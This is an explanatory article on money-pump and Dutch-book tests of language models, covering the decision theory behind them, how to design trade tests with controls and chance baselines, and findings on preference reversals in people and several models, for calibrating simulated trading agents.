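# Money-pump and betting tests of language models, and their use in calibrating simulated agents

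## What the tests measure and why a simulation needs the result

Money-pump tests and betting tests check whether someone can take money from a decision-maker for certain, using only the decision-maker's own preferences or probability estimates. Philosophers and economists developed the arguments behind these tests to work out what makes preferences and beliefs rational. More recently, researchers have applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who build simulations with AI traders or negotiators have to decide how easily those agents lose money to a clever counterpart, and testing a real model can supply an estimate.

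### A money pump with three items

An agent is anything that makes choices. It prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered only those two. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and none of the three is its favorite.

Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a professor choosing among three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs only a little pay. But the professor also prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of pay. The dean knows all this and charges $20 for each change of contract. If the professor starts with contract A and $100 in cash, the meeting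 goes like this:

| Trade | Contract held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $100 |
| Gives up A for C, pays $20 | C | $80 |
| Gives up C for B, pays $20 | B | $60 |
| Gives up B for A, pays $20 | A | $40 |

The professor is back at the original contract and $60 poorer. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that returns the agent to its starting point with less money. One complete round is called a lap. The professor's preferences have not changed, so the dean can begin a second lap, and the professor runs out of cash at the fifth trade.

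The pump only works if the professor will pay. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, however small, to get it. The pump also requires the professor to judge each trade separately. An agent that foresees the whole series can turn down some of the offers, though other arrangements of the offers also work on agents with foresight.

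Cycles can come from ordinary tastes. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

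### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is the betting equivalent of a money pump, which uses trades. In this test, an agent's probability for an event is the price at which it would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If an agent gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, an exploiter (the person, script or program that chooses which bets or trades to offer) can sell it both bets for a total of 1.10. The agent collects 1 whichever outcome occurs, so it loses 0.10 even though each bet was fair by its own probabilities.

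If the agent had said 0.4 and 0.5, the exploiter would have bought both bets from it for 0.90 and collected 1. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 protect the agent whether the exploiter buys or sells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, axiom by axiom, that any prices that break the rules of probability allow a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Probabilities that obey the rules are called coherent.

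The bets can also be offered one after another. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) deals with sequences of contracts that are each fair at the forecaster's valuation when offered, but together produce a sure loss. This can happen whenever the forecaster's current valuation of a payoff differs from the one it expects to have after updating on new information.

Coherence differs from accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% will be badly wrong, but nobody can make a Dutch book against those forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give this example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They score a set of probabilities by its arbitrage profit, the largest profit per unit staked that an exploiter can guarantee by betting against it. In the case of 0.6 and 0.5, the exploiter stakes two units to win 0.10, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. For larger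 sets of events, a linear program finds the best combination of bets.

### Dominated sequences

Wlodek Rabinowicz treats money pumps and Dutch books as one family of arguments, in which an agent's choices guarantee that it ends up worse off, even though the exploiter knows no more than the agent does. Such choices form a dominated sequence, a series whose result is certain to be worse than that of another series the agent could have chosen. For example, the professor could have refused all three swaps and kept contract A with $100, and the bettor could have declined both bets.

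An agent can follow a dominated sequence without anyone profiting from it, for example by turning down a free $10. Gustafsson gives a case in which even an agent with faultless preferences has to forgo a sure gain. An exploiter offers the agent a little more money at each step of an unending series. The agent may stop at any point and keep its winnings, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, one more step would have left it richer. Gustafsson concludes that paying for what one could have kept for free indicates a defect, but merely missing a sure gain does not. A test of language models must make the same distinction, because scoring every missed gain as an exploitation would count some agents as exploited when nobody can exploit them.

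### Implied and realised exploitability

Implied exploitability is the loss an exploiter could have caused a model, calculated from the model's answers to a list of separate questions without offering it the trades or bets. Realised exploitability is the loss the model incurs when someone offers it the trades or bets and it accepts them. Most published studies report implied exploitability.

Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in a given range, with each question in its own session, and computed the arbitrage profit from the answers. They never showed the models a bet. Average profits ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar state that nobody can trade on these predictions and that the "profits" measure how incoherent the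 answers are.

For preferences, the calculation starts with a search for cycles. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes one procedure. The experimenters give a model a problem with a clear objective and several kinds of resource, then ask which of two resource units it would rather have. They repeat the question for every pair among six cards from a card game. They turn the answers into a directed graph and list all its cycles, then ask the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. If the model says yes, an exploiter relying on that cycle may find that the model has abandoned it by the third trade.

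A model might also state cyclic preferences and still refuse the trades for other reasons. An answer of "A rather than B" doesn't include a price, so the model may prefer A and decline to pay $20 for it, or even one cent. The model can also refuse to bet at all, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, always allows an incoherent agent to prevent a sure loss.

The context, meaning the text a model can see when it answers, probably matters more than either. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that models will contradict themselves when each question arrives in a fresh session, because nothing ties one answer to the next. In a single running conversation, the model can see that it has already chosen A over B and B over C, and can stick with A when offered C. Goldstein compares this to what philosophers call resolute choice, where an agent keeps to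 its earlier decisions even if it would now prefer something else. A pump consists of successive offers, so the model can see its earlier trades unless the exploiter can wipe the context between them.

A model's stated or estimated preferences may not predict its choices. Two studies start from this concern, though neither is a money-pump test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) observes that most studies of model preferences record what models say they would prefer, with no consequences attached. In that study, twenty models from ten providers chose among tasks and then performed the ones they chose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the decisions a model makes with the actions that would be best according to its elicited or estimated preferences.

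Implied exploitability can also understate how exploitable a model is. An agent may accept bets that are unfair by its own probabilities, and such bets can add up to a sure loss. So a model whose answers are perfectly coherent, and whose implied exploitability is therefore zero, could still lose money to an exploiter who persuades it to make bad trades.

### The agent that nobody can pump

An agent-based simulation is a program in which many simulated decision-makers interact over a series of time steps under fixed rules. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical simulated market. At each step, the program picks one trader at random to place an order, and an order book matches buyers with sellers by price and then by time of arrival. The study proposes a new kind of trader, in which a language model supplies the inclination to buy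 or sell and a conventional rule sets the price.

A simulated agent is simpler to write if it has one utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every final outcome, and always picks the option that scores highest. The dean cannot get such an agent to complete a lap of swaps if it values money. Write u(A, 100) for the utility of holding contract A with $100. The agent makes the first swap only if u(C, 80) is greater than u(A, 100), the second only if u(B, 60) is greater than u(C, 80), and the third only if u(A, 40) is greater than u(B, 60). Together, these conditions require u(A, 40) to be greater than u(A, 100), which is false for an agent that values money, so it must refuse at least one swap. The same reasoning applies to a lap of any finite length.

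Lehman and Kemeny each proved a matching theorem for bets in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss. Each bet at such a price has an expected value of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so the whole set does too, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value. Gustafsson argues that agents who maximise expected utility avoid exploitation even by the unending series of offers, provided they look ahead.

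The utility function covers only final outcomes, because if it could also depend on how the agent reached them, any behaviour would maximise some utility function. For example, the professor might enjoy swapping contracts enough to pay $60 to do so.

The proof also shows only that a maximiser is safe from pumps, not that a model which escapes a few pumps is a maximiser. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there are no coherence theorems*, similarly objects that the standard theorem on expected utility does not mention exploitation, so connecting the two takes a separate argument with its own assumptions. Exact equivalences do exist for particular kinds of data. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites one for shopping records, which are free of money pumps if and only if some well-behaved utility function, minus spending, explains every purchase. But this doesn't establish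 how the shopper would behave beyond the recorded purchases.

If a simulation's AI agents are hard-coded as maximisers with coherent beliefs and foresight, their vulnerability to exploitation is zero by assumption. A finding that no exploiter managed to pump them then follows from the code and is no evidence about the systems the agents represent.

There is some reason to doubt that language models' choices are always transitive. Goldstein imagines a model that spreads its probability over four transitive preference orderings of A, B and C: 40% on A first, then B, then C; 20% on B, C, A; 20% on C, A, B; and 20% on C, B, A. When asked about one pair at a time, the model gives the more probable answer. It therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle, because each of those answers has 60% of the probability. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*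 (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes much the same explanation for the intransitive choices that models make in practice. It attributes them to a mixture of several consistent orderings, whereas earlier work had assumed one ordering plus noise.

Goldstein's conclusion from the argument, that next-word predictors are bound to be exploitable, seems too strong. The percentages are invented, and a model that put 90% on a single ordering and always gave its most likely answer would show no cycle. How often real models spread their probability across orderings widely enough to produce cycles has to be measured, and Goldstein calls for a benchmark of how often models behave incoherently. The existing findings do not point to one default value. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, and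 by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy them.

### What a simulation needs to know

Calibration here means setting a simulated agent's parameters from measurements of a real model, not the match between confidence and accuracy that forecasters mean by the word. Calibrating an agent's vulnerability requires at least three quantities.

A simulation needs to reflect how often an agent is exploited. The exploitability rate measures this as the share of test sequences in which the model ends with a guaranteed loss, for a stated model, setting and exploiter. The rate depends on who makes the offers as well as on who receives them. The philosophical literature does not help estimate it. *Money-Pump Arguments* explicitly does not assume that pumps are likely to arise, or that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm, because an argument about rationality requires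 only that a pump be possible.

The tests also measure the size of the loss. For a money pump, this is the total of the fees over one lap. For bets, it depends on the stakes and on how far the probabilities are from coherent. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* derives that, for bets over time when the forecaster's liability is limited, an exploiter can extract a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's starting wealth. D is the total variation distance between two predictive distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. If D is 0.25, the most the forecaster can lose this way is a fifth of its starting wealth.

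The third is whether the agent stops. Suppose an exploiter catches a simulated agent with probability r, each lap costs the agent c, and the agent continues after each lap with probability s. Its expected loss is then rc/(1 − s), provided it doesn't run out of money. With r at 0.2 and c at $60, an agent that continues half the time loses $24 on average, and one that continues nine times in ten loses $120. Answers collected in separate sessions can reveal a cycle and suggest a price for each trade, but they contain no information about s, because the model never completes a lap and then chooses whether to continue.

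## How to build a test from a sequence of trades

A trade test offers a model the swaps in a money pump and records whether it pays for them. The tester first collects the model's choices between pairs of items, looks for a cycle among them, and measures how much the model would pay for each swap in the cycle. Only actual trading measures how exploitable the model is in practice, so the tester then offers each swap for less than that amount, stopping when the model refuses one or has completed a fixed number of laps around the cycle.

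### Collecting the choices

Six items make fifteen pairs. The tester asks about each pair twice, once in each order, because many models favor an option based on its position in the list.

A model that always picks the first option can appear to have cyclic or transitive preferences, depending on how the tester orders the options. If the tester asks "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", the model picks A, then B, then C, which looks like a cycle. If the last question is "A or C" instead, its choices look transitive. It has no preference among the items in either case. Asking each question in both orders reveals this bias, because the model then contradicts itself on every pair.

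Averaging a model's answers over the two orders can hide the choices an exploiter would meet. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model. Averaged over all twelve sets, the choices of four of the five models fitted a single transitive ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle that no single set contains, just as majority votes can be cyclic when every voter is consistent. Because an exploiter deals with the model in one setting at a time, the tester should look for cycles within a setting and treat a pair as undecided if the answer flips with the order.

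Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities the model gave to the first token of its answer (a token is a word or part of a word). This produces a probability from a single query, but the model has no chance to reason before answering, and it may choose differently if it does. If the model will be allowed to reason during the trading, it should also be allowed to reason when these choices are measured.

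The tester also has to decide how often a model must pick A over B to count as preferring A. Wasson and colleagues tried thresholds of 50% and 90%. The higher one suits a trade test better, since the model has to act on three preferences in a row. A model that follows each preference 60% of the time makes all three trades only about 22% of the time, compared with about 73% for a model that follows each one 90% of the time.

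Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout each batch of questions, because it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. The role should then also stay the same during the trading.

### Finding a cycle

Statisticians call three items that form a cycle a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut to count them. In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others. The tester can therefore count the pairs that can be made from the items each item beat, and add up these counts to get the number of transitive triples. The remaining triples are cyclic. Suppose six items win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The counts are 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so 16 triples are transitive. Six items form 20 triples, so the other 4 are cyclic.

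Four cycles in 20 triples is slightly fewer than a model would average by flipping a coin for every pair. Three coin flips have eight possible patterns, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so an average of 25% of the triples, or five, would be cyclic.

The 25% is also close to the worst possible score when there are many items. The formulas in Pokharel and colleagues imply that at most 40% of the triples among six items can be cyclic, and at most about 28% among thirty. This maximum keeps falling towards 25% as the number of items grows. If 24% of the triples among thirty items are cyclic, the model's choices contain almost no ranking.

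A fixed script can exploit only contradictions that repeat, so a cycle that turns up once is just a candidate. The tester should ask the three questions again in fresh sessions and keep the cycle if it comes back in the same direction. Pokharel and colleagues distinguish judges that repeat the same contradictions in every run from judges that produce new ones each time.

A trade test needs a cycle among the model's majority choices, but some studies also use "intransitive" for weaker failures. Under strong stochastic transitivity, which Chawla and colleagues test, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time fails this test, but it still picks A more often than C, so there is no cycle to exploit. Chawla and colleagues found such failures even with the wording and order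 held fixed, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

### Setting the fee

The fee has to be smaller than the margin by which the model prefers the new item. Economists have several ways to measure that margin.

*Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism with people. A participant bids between $0 and $15 for a piece of text, and a computer then draws a random price from the same range. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the text at that price, and otherwise pays nothing. The best bid is the text's true worth, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good purchase. This works only if the bidder understands the rule, which a tester would have to check separately for a model.

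Researchers can also infer prices from choices alone. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models act as travel assistants and choose between options, then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much each feature was worth in money. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as waiting, and defined a model's price as the amount at which it accepts half the time.

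For a trade test, it seems best to offer the model the swap itself at a range of fees, because that question is almost the same as the one it will face later. A fee that the model accepts at least nine times in ten is a better choice than one it accepts half the time. A model that accepts each of three offers half the time completes a lap only 12.5% of the time, the same rate as if it chose at random.

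The question should also say that the model already owns the item it would give up. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found the reverse in models that reason before answering, which would sell an item for less than they would pay for it. Such a model may give up an item more readily than its answers about items it doesn't own would suggest.

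Fees also add up. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, gives the condition for a pump that charges the same fee at each step. Starting from A, the agent must prefer C minus one fee to A, then B minus two fees to C minus one fee, and then A minus three fees to B minus two fees. A model that becomes more careful as its balance falls could have the first of these preferences but not the last.

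*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that an agent's margin may be smaller than the smallest payment that exists. Gustafsson suggests in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the exploiter could instead charge the fee with some probability, but the post replies that arbitrarily small probabilities may not exist either. A tester who uses play money can divide it as finely as necessary, so the problem arises mainly when the fee is indivisible, such as one web search. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of losing a search at each swap, it completes a lap of three swaps without losing any 73% of the time. The loss is no longer certain, so the tester should report it separately from certain losses.

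### Making the offers

Play money is cheap, and the tester can set its amounts exactly, but the model may not care about it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) used coins as costs and rewards while models chose which letters to read, and noted that it isn't obvious what the coins meant to the models.

The alternative is to charge in something the model needs for a task, such as searches or working time. *AI Revealed Preferences* applies a similar idea to choices by making models perform the tasks they pick. However, the value of these resources changes as the task goes on. A model that has nearly finished an easy task loses nothing by giving away its last three searches. Whatever the currency, the tester should confirm that the model would rather have an item with 100 units than the same item with 94, because, as Gustafsson remarks, losing money is not irrational if you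 don't prefer having more of it.

The tester must also choose how much the model remembers. Running all the trades in one conversation resembles a chat with a persistent customer. Starting a new session for each trade, and showing the model only its current item and balance, comes closer to testing its pairwise preferences alone. It also resembles a situation where an exploiter approaches a new copy of the model each time. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a compromise in which models traded a stock over 30 rounds and carried written notes from one round to the next.

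The exploiter can be a fixed script that makes the same offers to every model, so other people can repeat the test and compare the results. It can also be adaptive, with a person or another model picking each offer after seeing the last reply. An adaptive exploiter can lower the fee after a refusal or start the cycle from a different item, and it will probably find losses that the script misses. It can even take money from a model that has no cycle. If the model's choice between A and B keeps changing, the exploiter can offer the swap back and forth and collect a fee each time. But the result then depends on the exploiter's skill, and an exploiter that is free to argue may win by lying about the items. A reasonable compromise is a script with a few fixed rules, such as "after a refusal, halve the fee and ask once more".

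Offers need a strict format, so that nobody has to judge whether a reply like "that sounds interesting" is an acceptance. In the 15,000 negotiations of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models made formal offers separately from their messages, so that a program could read every offer, acceptance and rejection. A trade test can do the same. The model can write anything in its messages, but items change hands only through a formal reply, and the program tracks who holds what.

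### A script and its ledger

Suppose a model has to translate 300 pages and can use one of three tools. Tool A makes the fewest errors and translates 50 pages an hour. Tool B makes slightly more errors but translates 55 pages an hour, and tool C makes slightly more errors than B but translates 60. The model also has 100 credits, and each credit buys a human check of one page.

In the earlier stages (the figures are invented), the model chose A over B and B over C for accuracy, and C over A for speed. It accepted each swap at least nine times in ten at fees of up to 5 credits for A to C, 4 for C to B, and 3 for B to A. The tester sets the fee at 2 credits.

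The model never sees the letters. It sees made-up names, say Vek for A, Lom for B and Tas for C. The opening message describes the tools and the credits, and says that offers may follow and that the model is free to turn down any of them. Each offer then has the same form: "You hold Vek and 100 credits. You can keep Vek and 100 credits, or take Tas and 98 credits. Reply with the name of the tool you want." The order of the two options changes at random from offer to offer. The run might go like this:

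| Offer | Reply | Tool held | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | A | 100 |
| Give A and 2 credits for C | Accepts | C | 98 |
| Give C and 2 credits for B | Accepts | B | 96 |
| Give B and 2 credits for A | Accepts | A | 94 |
| Give A and 2 credits for C | Refuses | A | 94 |

The tester records one completed lap, a loss of 6 credits, and a refusal at the start of the second lap. The refusal is evidence of how readily a model keeps trading after it has been exploited, and a test that always ended after one lap could not provide that evidence. With a limit of five laps, a model that never refused would finish with 70 credits, and the tester would record its result as "at least five laps" because it might have continued.

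A model may also stop in the middle of a lap. If it accepts two swaps and refuses the third, it holds B and 96 credits. It has given up A, which its own answers ranked above B, but the loss can't be stated in credits until it gets A back. Such runs should go in a separate column and not count as completed laps.

### Whether to announce the sequence

In this script, the model learns about each offer only when it arrives, so it is hard to blame a loss on the model's preferences. Gustafsson accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a pump is a compelling argument against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to an exploiter who knows more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly argues that an artificial agent's loss may come from not knowing which trades are coming, or from being unable to plan backwards from the last one, rather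 than from defective preferences.

Suppose the tester announces all three swaps at the start and says that the first refusal will end the trading. An agent with cyclic preferences and foresight can then work backwards. At the third offer it would hold B and would pay to get A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and 94 credits. Refusing the second offer means keeping C and 98 credits, which the agent prefers, so it would refuse. It therefore accepts the first offer, because it prefers C with 98 credits to A with 100, and refuses the second.

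The foresight objection to money pumps means that a model which stops after one swap has not shown that its preferences are transitive.

Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. In one arrangement, which Rabinowicz also uses, the exploiter makes exactly three offers, and if the agent refuses one, the next offer repeats it. The agent's final position depends only on how many offers it accepts: one leads to C with 98 credits, two to B with 96, and three to A with 94. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds. If it accepted the first offer, then accepting the second leads to A with 94 and refusing leads to B with 96, and it prefers A. If it refused the first, then accepting the second leads to B with 96 and refusing leads to C with 98, and it prefers B. Since it will accept the second offer either way, the first offer is a choice between A with 94 and B with 96. The agent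 therefore accepts all three offers, knowing where this leads, and loses 6 credits.

Gustafsson admits a weakness here. The agent has to trust that it would still choose rationally after having made an irrational choice, and it isn't clear why it should. The *Upfront Money Pump* avoids this problem. The agent holds A, and the exploiter announces up to three offers, each of which ends the trading if the agent accepts it:

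1. Pay 2 credits and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So turning down the first offer leads to B. The agent prefers A with 98 credits to B with 100, so it accepts the first offer and pays 2 credits for the tool it already has. Every choice this reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake.

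These designs support different conclusions:

| Design | What an agent with cyclic preferences and foresight does | What a loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Three swaps, unannounced | Cannot plan, so judges each offer alone | An exploiter can take credits in this setting, for whatever reason |
| Three swaps, announced, first refusal ends trading | Accepts one swap and stops | Weak planning, whether or not the preferences are cyclic |
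| Three offers, announced, refused offers return | Accepts all three | Cyclic preferences, if the model plans well |
| Upfront payment, announced | Pays at once | Cyclic preferences, if the model plans well |

The condition in the last two rows needs its own test. The tester can give the model a decision with the same structure but with sums of money as the prizes, so that there is a right answer. A model that gets this decision wrong probably isn't working backwards through the tools either.

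To support a claim about a model's preferences, the tester should announce the sequence of trades in advance. In a simulation, the agents should know what their real counterparts would know, and real exploiters seldom publish a schedule. Thornley later wrote that knowing the trades in advance seemed a less convincing assumption for predicting what advanced artificial agents will do. These points favor using the unannounced test to calibrate agents in most simulated markets, as long as nobody presents the results as a measure of irrationality.

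### Models that stick to a plan

A model might also refuse the swaps through resolute choice, by keeping to an early decision not to trade. In the *Upfront Money Pump*, a resolute agent with cyclic preferences can plan to refuse every swap, and so finish with A and all 100 credits.

Gustafsson considers several accounts of how such a plan could work and rejects them all as a defense of cyclic preferences. If the agent still prefers to swap when the third offer comes and refuses anyway, it is acting against its own preference. If making the plan changes its preferences, it escaped by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was the problem. If making the plan leaves it unable to swap, it had an option to bind itself at the start that the original problem didn't include. Or the agent might care about the history of the trades, so that it prefers B to "A with 94 credits when I could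 have had A with 100". Gustafsson answers that the 6 credits are by then a sunk cost, which it is irrational to care about.

This last reply seems the least convincing for the purposes of a test. An agent that dislikes being exploited keeps its money, which would make it useful to a trading company. The argument is also about whether such an agent is rational, but a resolute model doesn't pay, and the exploitability rate depends only on whether the model pays.

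The designer of a simulation does need to know how long a refusal protects the model from exploitation. After a refusal, the tester can ask the three pairwise questions again, both in the same conversation and in a fresh session. If the cycle is gone in the original conversation but present in the fresh session, the model's preferences changed only within that conversation, and an exploiter who can start a new one gets another chance. If the cycle is present in both, the model is refusing trades that fit its stated preferences, perhaps because of a plan.

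Thornley describes a rule that gives similar protection to agents whose preferences have gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two items if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a small bonus is added to one of them. If it were indifferent, any bonus would create a preference. An agent with a gap between A and B might swap A for B, and then B for A minus 2 credits, even though its preferences contain no cycle. Thornley's rule is never to choose something worse than an option you have already turned down. The agent can then swap A for B but must refuse A minus 2 credits, and since it doesn't prefer that to B, the rule never makes it act against a preference. When a model splits its choices evenly on a pair, the tester should therefore ask again with a small bonus added to one item, to distinguish a gap from indifference. A loss built on such pairs is real, but the model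 could have avoided it without acting against its preferences.

### Controls

A model that accepts every offer loses credits just as quickly as one with cyclic preferences. In people, survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this bias in people. Four extra offers or sequences help distinguish a habit of accepting from a preference.

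- *A plainly bad offer.* The model can pay 2 credits to keep the tool it already holds. The offer must say that nothing else will follow, because in the *Upfront Money Pump* the same payment buys protection from later swaps and a clever agent may have a reason to make it.
- *The lap in reverse.* Rabinowicz describes a pump that runs backwards and pays the agent. It offers B for A, then C for B, then A for C, with a bonus of 2 credits each time. An agent that accepts all three gets A back with 106 credits. An agent with the cyclic preferences refuses at the first step, because it prefers A to B by more than 2 credits.
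- *A good sequence.* The tester takes three other items that the model ranks firmly and offers swaps from the worst to the middle one and then to the best, at the usual fee.
- *The whole lap as one deal.* The model chooses between keeping A with 100 credits and making all three swaps, which would leave it with A and 94 credits. Rabinowicz argues that pumps work only on agents that decide each trade separately. A model that refuses this deal but completes the lap step by step fits that description.

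Different kinds of model should respond to these offers in different ways:

| Model | Pump, one step at a time | Plainly bad offer | Reversed lap | Good sequence | Lap as one deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cyclic preferences, judges each offer alone | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Has transitive preferences | Refuses at least one swap | Refuses | Depends on its margins | Accepts | Refuses |
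| Agrees to everything | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Never trades | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Picks whichever option comes first | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

Real models will fall between these rows. A model that accepts 30% of the plainly bad offers and 95% of the pump's offers is probably agreeable and also has cyclic preferences, and the tester should report both figures.

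The tools' names also need a control, because letters and numbers have an order, and words like "upgrade" or "premium" hint at the right answer. Made-up names avoid most of this, especially if the tester reassigns them to the tools at random between runs. Another useful check is to ask the pairwise questions about three tools with identical descriptions, since a cycle among those can only come from the names, the order of presentation or chance. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* avoids questions that end in "don't you agree", because it isn't always clear what a "yes" to them means. Having the model reply with the name of a tool avoids this problem.

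Finally, the model may have misread the ledger. The tester can ask it which tool and how many credits it has, what it would have after the next swap, and whether A with 94 credits is better or worse than A with 100. Asking during the run could alert the model to the pump, so the tester can copy the conversation after each swap and question the copy instead. If the copies all answer correctly and the original still completes the lap, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

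### What chance alone would produce

A model that flipped a coin at each offer would accept three in a row, and so complete a lap, 12.5% of the time. A completion rate near 12.5% is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences, however many credits the model lost.

The figure applies only to a script that ends at the first refusal or stops after three offers. If the exploiter repeats refused offers and can make up to six in total, a coin-flipping model accepts at least three, and so completes a lap, about 66% of the time. The tester should work out the baseline for the stopping rule the test uses.

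The reported rate also depends on which runs go into the denominator. If a model chooses by coin flip, a quarter of triples will produce a cycle, and if it also accepts trades by coin flip, it will accept all three trades in an eighth of those. Two studies of this same behavior could report a rate of about 3% if they count every triple tested, or 12.5% if they count only the triples that reached the trading stage.

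An agreeable model needs a higher baseline than a coin flip. If it accepts 80% of offers that do nothing for it, it will complete 51% of three-trade laps even with no preferences about the tools. The fairest baseline is therefore the cube of the model's own acceptance rate on the plainly bad offers, and the results are evidence about preferences only to the extent that its lap completion rate exceeds that baseline.

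## What trade and preference tests have found

Economists have run money pumps on human volunteers, whereas most studies of language models measure only implied exploitability.

### Money pumps with human volunteers

The human experiments exploited a pattern called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

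An exploiter can profit from such a person in three trades. The exploiter sells them the riskier gamble at the high price they put on it, lets them swap it for the safer gamble, which they prefer, and then buys the safer gamble back at the low price they put on it. The person ends up with no gamble and less money than before. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage*, put volunteers through such trades. The trades reduced the gap between the two prices when preferences reversed, but had little effect on how often reversals occurred.

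Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found much faster learning. They used a simpler set-up and repeated the trades with the same people, whose reversals disappeared after three transactions. The simpler set-up may explain the difference, since people learn from a loss more easily when they can see what caused it.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether exploiting people's preference reversals in one setting also reduces reversals in another where nobody exploits them. In *Rationality Spillovers*, volunteers made choices in a real-money market and hypothetical choices about wildlife. When the experimenters exploited reversals in the market, the volunteers made fewer reversals in both settings. They mostly did so by lowering the price they put on the riskier gamble, and kept choosing the same gambles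 as before.

These results matter for modeling when a simulated agent stops. The formula rc/(1 − s) assumes that the agent is equally likely to continue after every lap. In the earlier example, an agent that continued nine times in ten lost $120 on average. If it never went beyond a third lap, it would lose only about $33. People who learn as quickly as Chu and Chu's volunteers are closer to the agent with the three-lap limit, but a language model may not retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

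### Preference reversals in four models

In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered 25,920 questions about gambles, each in a separate session. For each of 28 pairs of gambles like those in the human studies, each model was asked which gamble it preferred and, in two further questions, what price it would sell each one for. Every question was asked ten times in each of three formats, at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting the provider offered.

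The choices and prices came from different sessions, so the experiment compared percentages. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher than the riskier one only 35% of the time. If you pick one choice and one pair of prices at random, the probability that the model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher is 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. The probability of the opposite contradiction is 0.2 × 0.35, or 7%. The inconsistency rate is the sum, 59%.

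In the main format, which gave probabilities as decimals, the averages over the four models were:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |

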